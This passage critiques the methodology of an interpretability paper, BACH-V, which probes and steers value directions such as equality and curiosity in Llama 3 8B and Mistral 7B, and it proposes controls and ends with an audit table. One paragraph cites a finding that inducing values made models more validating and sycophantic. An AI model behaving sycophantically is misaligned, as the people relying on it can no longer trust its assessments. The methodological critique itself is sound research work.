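This weakens the claim in *BACH-V* less than it would weaken a claim that the models favour equality, because the paper is mostly about whether models understand values, and people can understand a value they reject. But *BACH-V* also argues that value representations regulate decisions, and some readers will take "value representations" to mean values that the models hold.

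The decision texts can't settle the matter, because the models were told to write them from the viewpoint of an assigned value. A high score may reflect that instruction, as with Han and colleagues' prompted vectors. *BACH-V* doesn't report whether the probe's scores predict ordinary, unsteered choices.

Other work gives reasons to expect a gap between the two. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* found that values measured by questioning models correlated only weakly with the actions the models preferred. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, report that models' rankings of values are unstable and shift under persuasion, most of all when it uses scenarios, so a single reading would be poor evidence of a lasting priority. *VALUEFLOW* adds that current evaluations detect whether a value is present but don't measure its intensity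 on a calibrated scale. Most choices between values depend on intensity, since a model can hold both equality and efficiency as values and still have to pick one.

### The predicted answer always came first

The decision test with steering comes closest to showing that a direction affects what a model prefers, but it always listed the researchers' predicted answer first, a flaw that would be easy to fix. The prompt that generated the dilemmas made the first action, A, reflect the value and the second, B, reflect something else. The other steering questions had the same flaw, since the predicted answer was "yes" and they offered it before "no".

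A vector that pushed the model towards the first answer would pass all these tests, and subtracting it would push the model away from that answer. All ten vectors could share such a bias, because the researchers built them from the same kind of contrast, between explanations of an abstract idea and explanations of unrelated scenes. The vectors could therefore share a component that has nothing to do with any one value.

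One printed example shows how the answer letters can mislead. A waiter offers a free dessert to two friends who have finished their meal. Action A is to accept, and action B is to decline because they are full. Without steering, Llama 3 8B answered "A" but copied the text of B, declining the dessert. With the satiety vector subtracted, it answered "B" but argued for accepting. The model switched from declining to accepting in its text, although the letters indicate the reverse.

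The questions about whether a reply was reasonable raise a similar doubt. In all eight examples, Mistral 7B called the reply reasonable when the researchers added the vector at the highest strength shown. Six of the replies were flat refusals. One refused a request for detailed data on how drugs affect dopamine, and the curiosity vector changed Mistral's verdict on it from "unknown" to "yes". It's hard to see why more curiosity would have this effect, though a general tendency to approve would explain it. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that inducing any of the values they studied made models more validating and sycophantic. A few examples can't show how common this is in *BACH-V*.

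The study compared mismatched probes but not mismatched steering vectors. Adding the curiosity vector while the model answers dilemmas about equality would show whether the equality vector has an effect that the curiosity vector lacks. Some spillover would be reasonable because values are related. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang et al., 2026) found that steering one cultural value also moved another, and the pattern mirrored correlations in surveys of people. Arora and colleagues found that inducing one value brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. The equality vector should still affect answers about equality more than other vectors do.

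*BACH-V* also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the scaling factors that set the strength of the vectors. For equality in Llama 3 8B, the factor was 0.05 for events, 0.02 for the generated dilemmas and 0.08 for the conversations. If the researchers chose these numbers by looking at the results, the effects are probably inflated, and random vectors would need the same amount of tuning to be a fair control. Even a vector that passed these tests might be one of many with the same effect on the choices.

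### Same words, opposite views

The most important missing test would use texts that support and reject a value in the same vocabulary. Here is one pair:

- The council was right to choose equality and wrong to choose efficiency, the report concluded.
- The council was right to choose efficiency and wrong to choose equality, the report concluded.

The sentences contain the same words, so a difference in score can't come from the vocabulary. It could come from word order, so half the pairs should put "wrong" before "right". The two versions share their first six words, so their scores can't differ before the seventh, and averaging over all the words would dilute any difference. The researcher should also report the score at the final full stop, which both versions share. People should write the pairs in many formats, so that the result doesn't depend on a single template.

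With text alone, the researcher can't separate what a passage supports from what the model prefers. To separate them, the researcher could train two copies of one model, one to choose equality in dilemmas and the other to choose efficiency. Both copies would then read new dilemmas, and the probe would score their activations before they answered.

| Comparison | If the probe detects the topic | If it detects the text's view | If it detects the model's preference |
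|---|---|---|---|
| Text supporting equality, against unrelated text | Supporting text higher | Supporting text higher | Little difference |
| Text supporting equality, against text rejecting it | Little difference | Supporting text higher | Little difference |
| Copy trained to choose equality, against copy trained to choose efficiency, on the same dilemma | Little difference | Little difference | First copy higher |

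*BACH-V* has already made something like the first comparison, and the scores depended strongly on the text. The model was the same throughout, so a fixed preference can't explain the differences. A defender could fairly reply that a value only becomes active in relevant situations. If so, the equality probe should respond less in a model that gives equality little weight, which the two trained copies would test. Training could also change the activations in ways unrelated to equality, so the researcher should check that the curiosity probe doesn't separate the copies just as well.

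The second comparison needs enough pairs to detect a small difference if one exists. Suppose texts about equality score 0.20 higher than unrelated ones, and the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.007 either side of the average difference, which is narrow enough to detect an effect of 0.02 from the text's view, one-tenth the effect of its topic.

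If the probe fails to distinguish the two views, an auditor could train a new one on supporting and rejecting texts to look for information that separates them, holding out some formats for testing.

The same approach would improve the steering test. Half the dilemmas should put the equality option first, as answer A, and half should put it second. A vector that only made the model favour the first answer might raise the share of A answers from 50% to 70% in both halves. The model would then choose the equality option 70% of the time in one half and 30% in the other, an average of 50%. A vector that made the model favour equality would raise the equality option's share in both halves.

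### The audit in one table

| Check | Embedding error it guards against | What *BACH-V* reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the test return an unremarkable answer? | Analogy queries that could not return "doctor" | An "unknown" option, but abstract texts with near-certain answers | Sound for probes; the abstract steering result tells us little |
| Do other contrast examples agree? | Gendered word pairs that disagreed about the same jobs | One training set per value, with transfer to events | Partly met |
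| Are the labels independent? | Word lists that already contained the stereotype | GPT-4o as writer and labeller; three other models rated the events | Partly met; no human ratings |
| Does the score show the size of the effect? | Large WEAT effect sizes from tiny differences | Full tables of probe scores; steering effects only as plots | Met for probes, not for steering |
| Could something else explain the score? | Word frequency that looked like gender bias | Matched against mismatched probes, but the value's name in every relevant training sentence | General moral language ruled out; the value's name not |
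| Does it beat a baseline? | Gender scores that also appeared in shuffled text | No word-based classifier, untrained network or random direction | Open |
| Does it repeat? | Rare words whose scores changed with the random seed | Similar results in six models, but no repeated runs | Partly met |
| Does it predict behaviour? | WEAT scores that failed to predict errors in applications | No comparison with unsteered choices | Open |
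| Does the direction have a specific effect? | Debiasing that left gender information in place | Opposite effects from adding and subtracting, with the predicted answer always first | An effect, but perhaps not specific to the value |
| Does the name fit? | Closeness to pleasant words described as a better chance of an interview | Labels for how strongly words bring a value to mind | Supports "this text is about equality", not "this model favours equality" |
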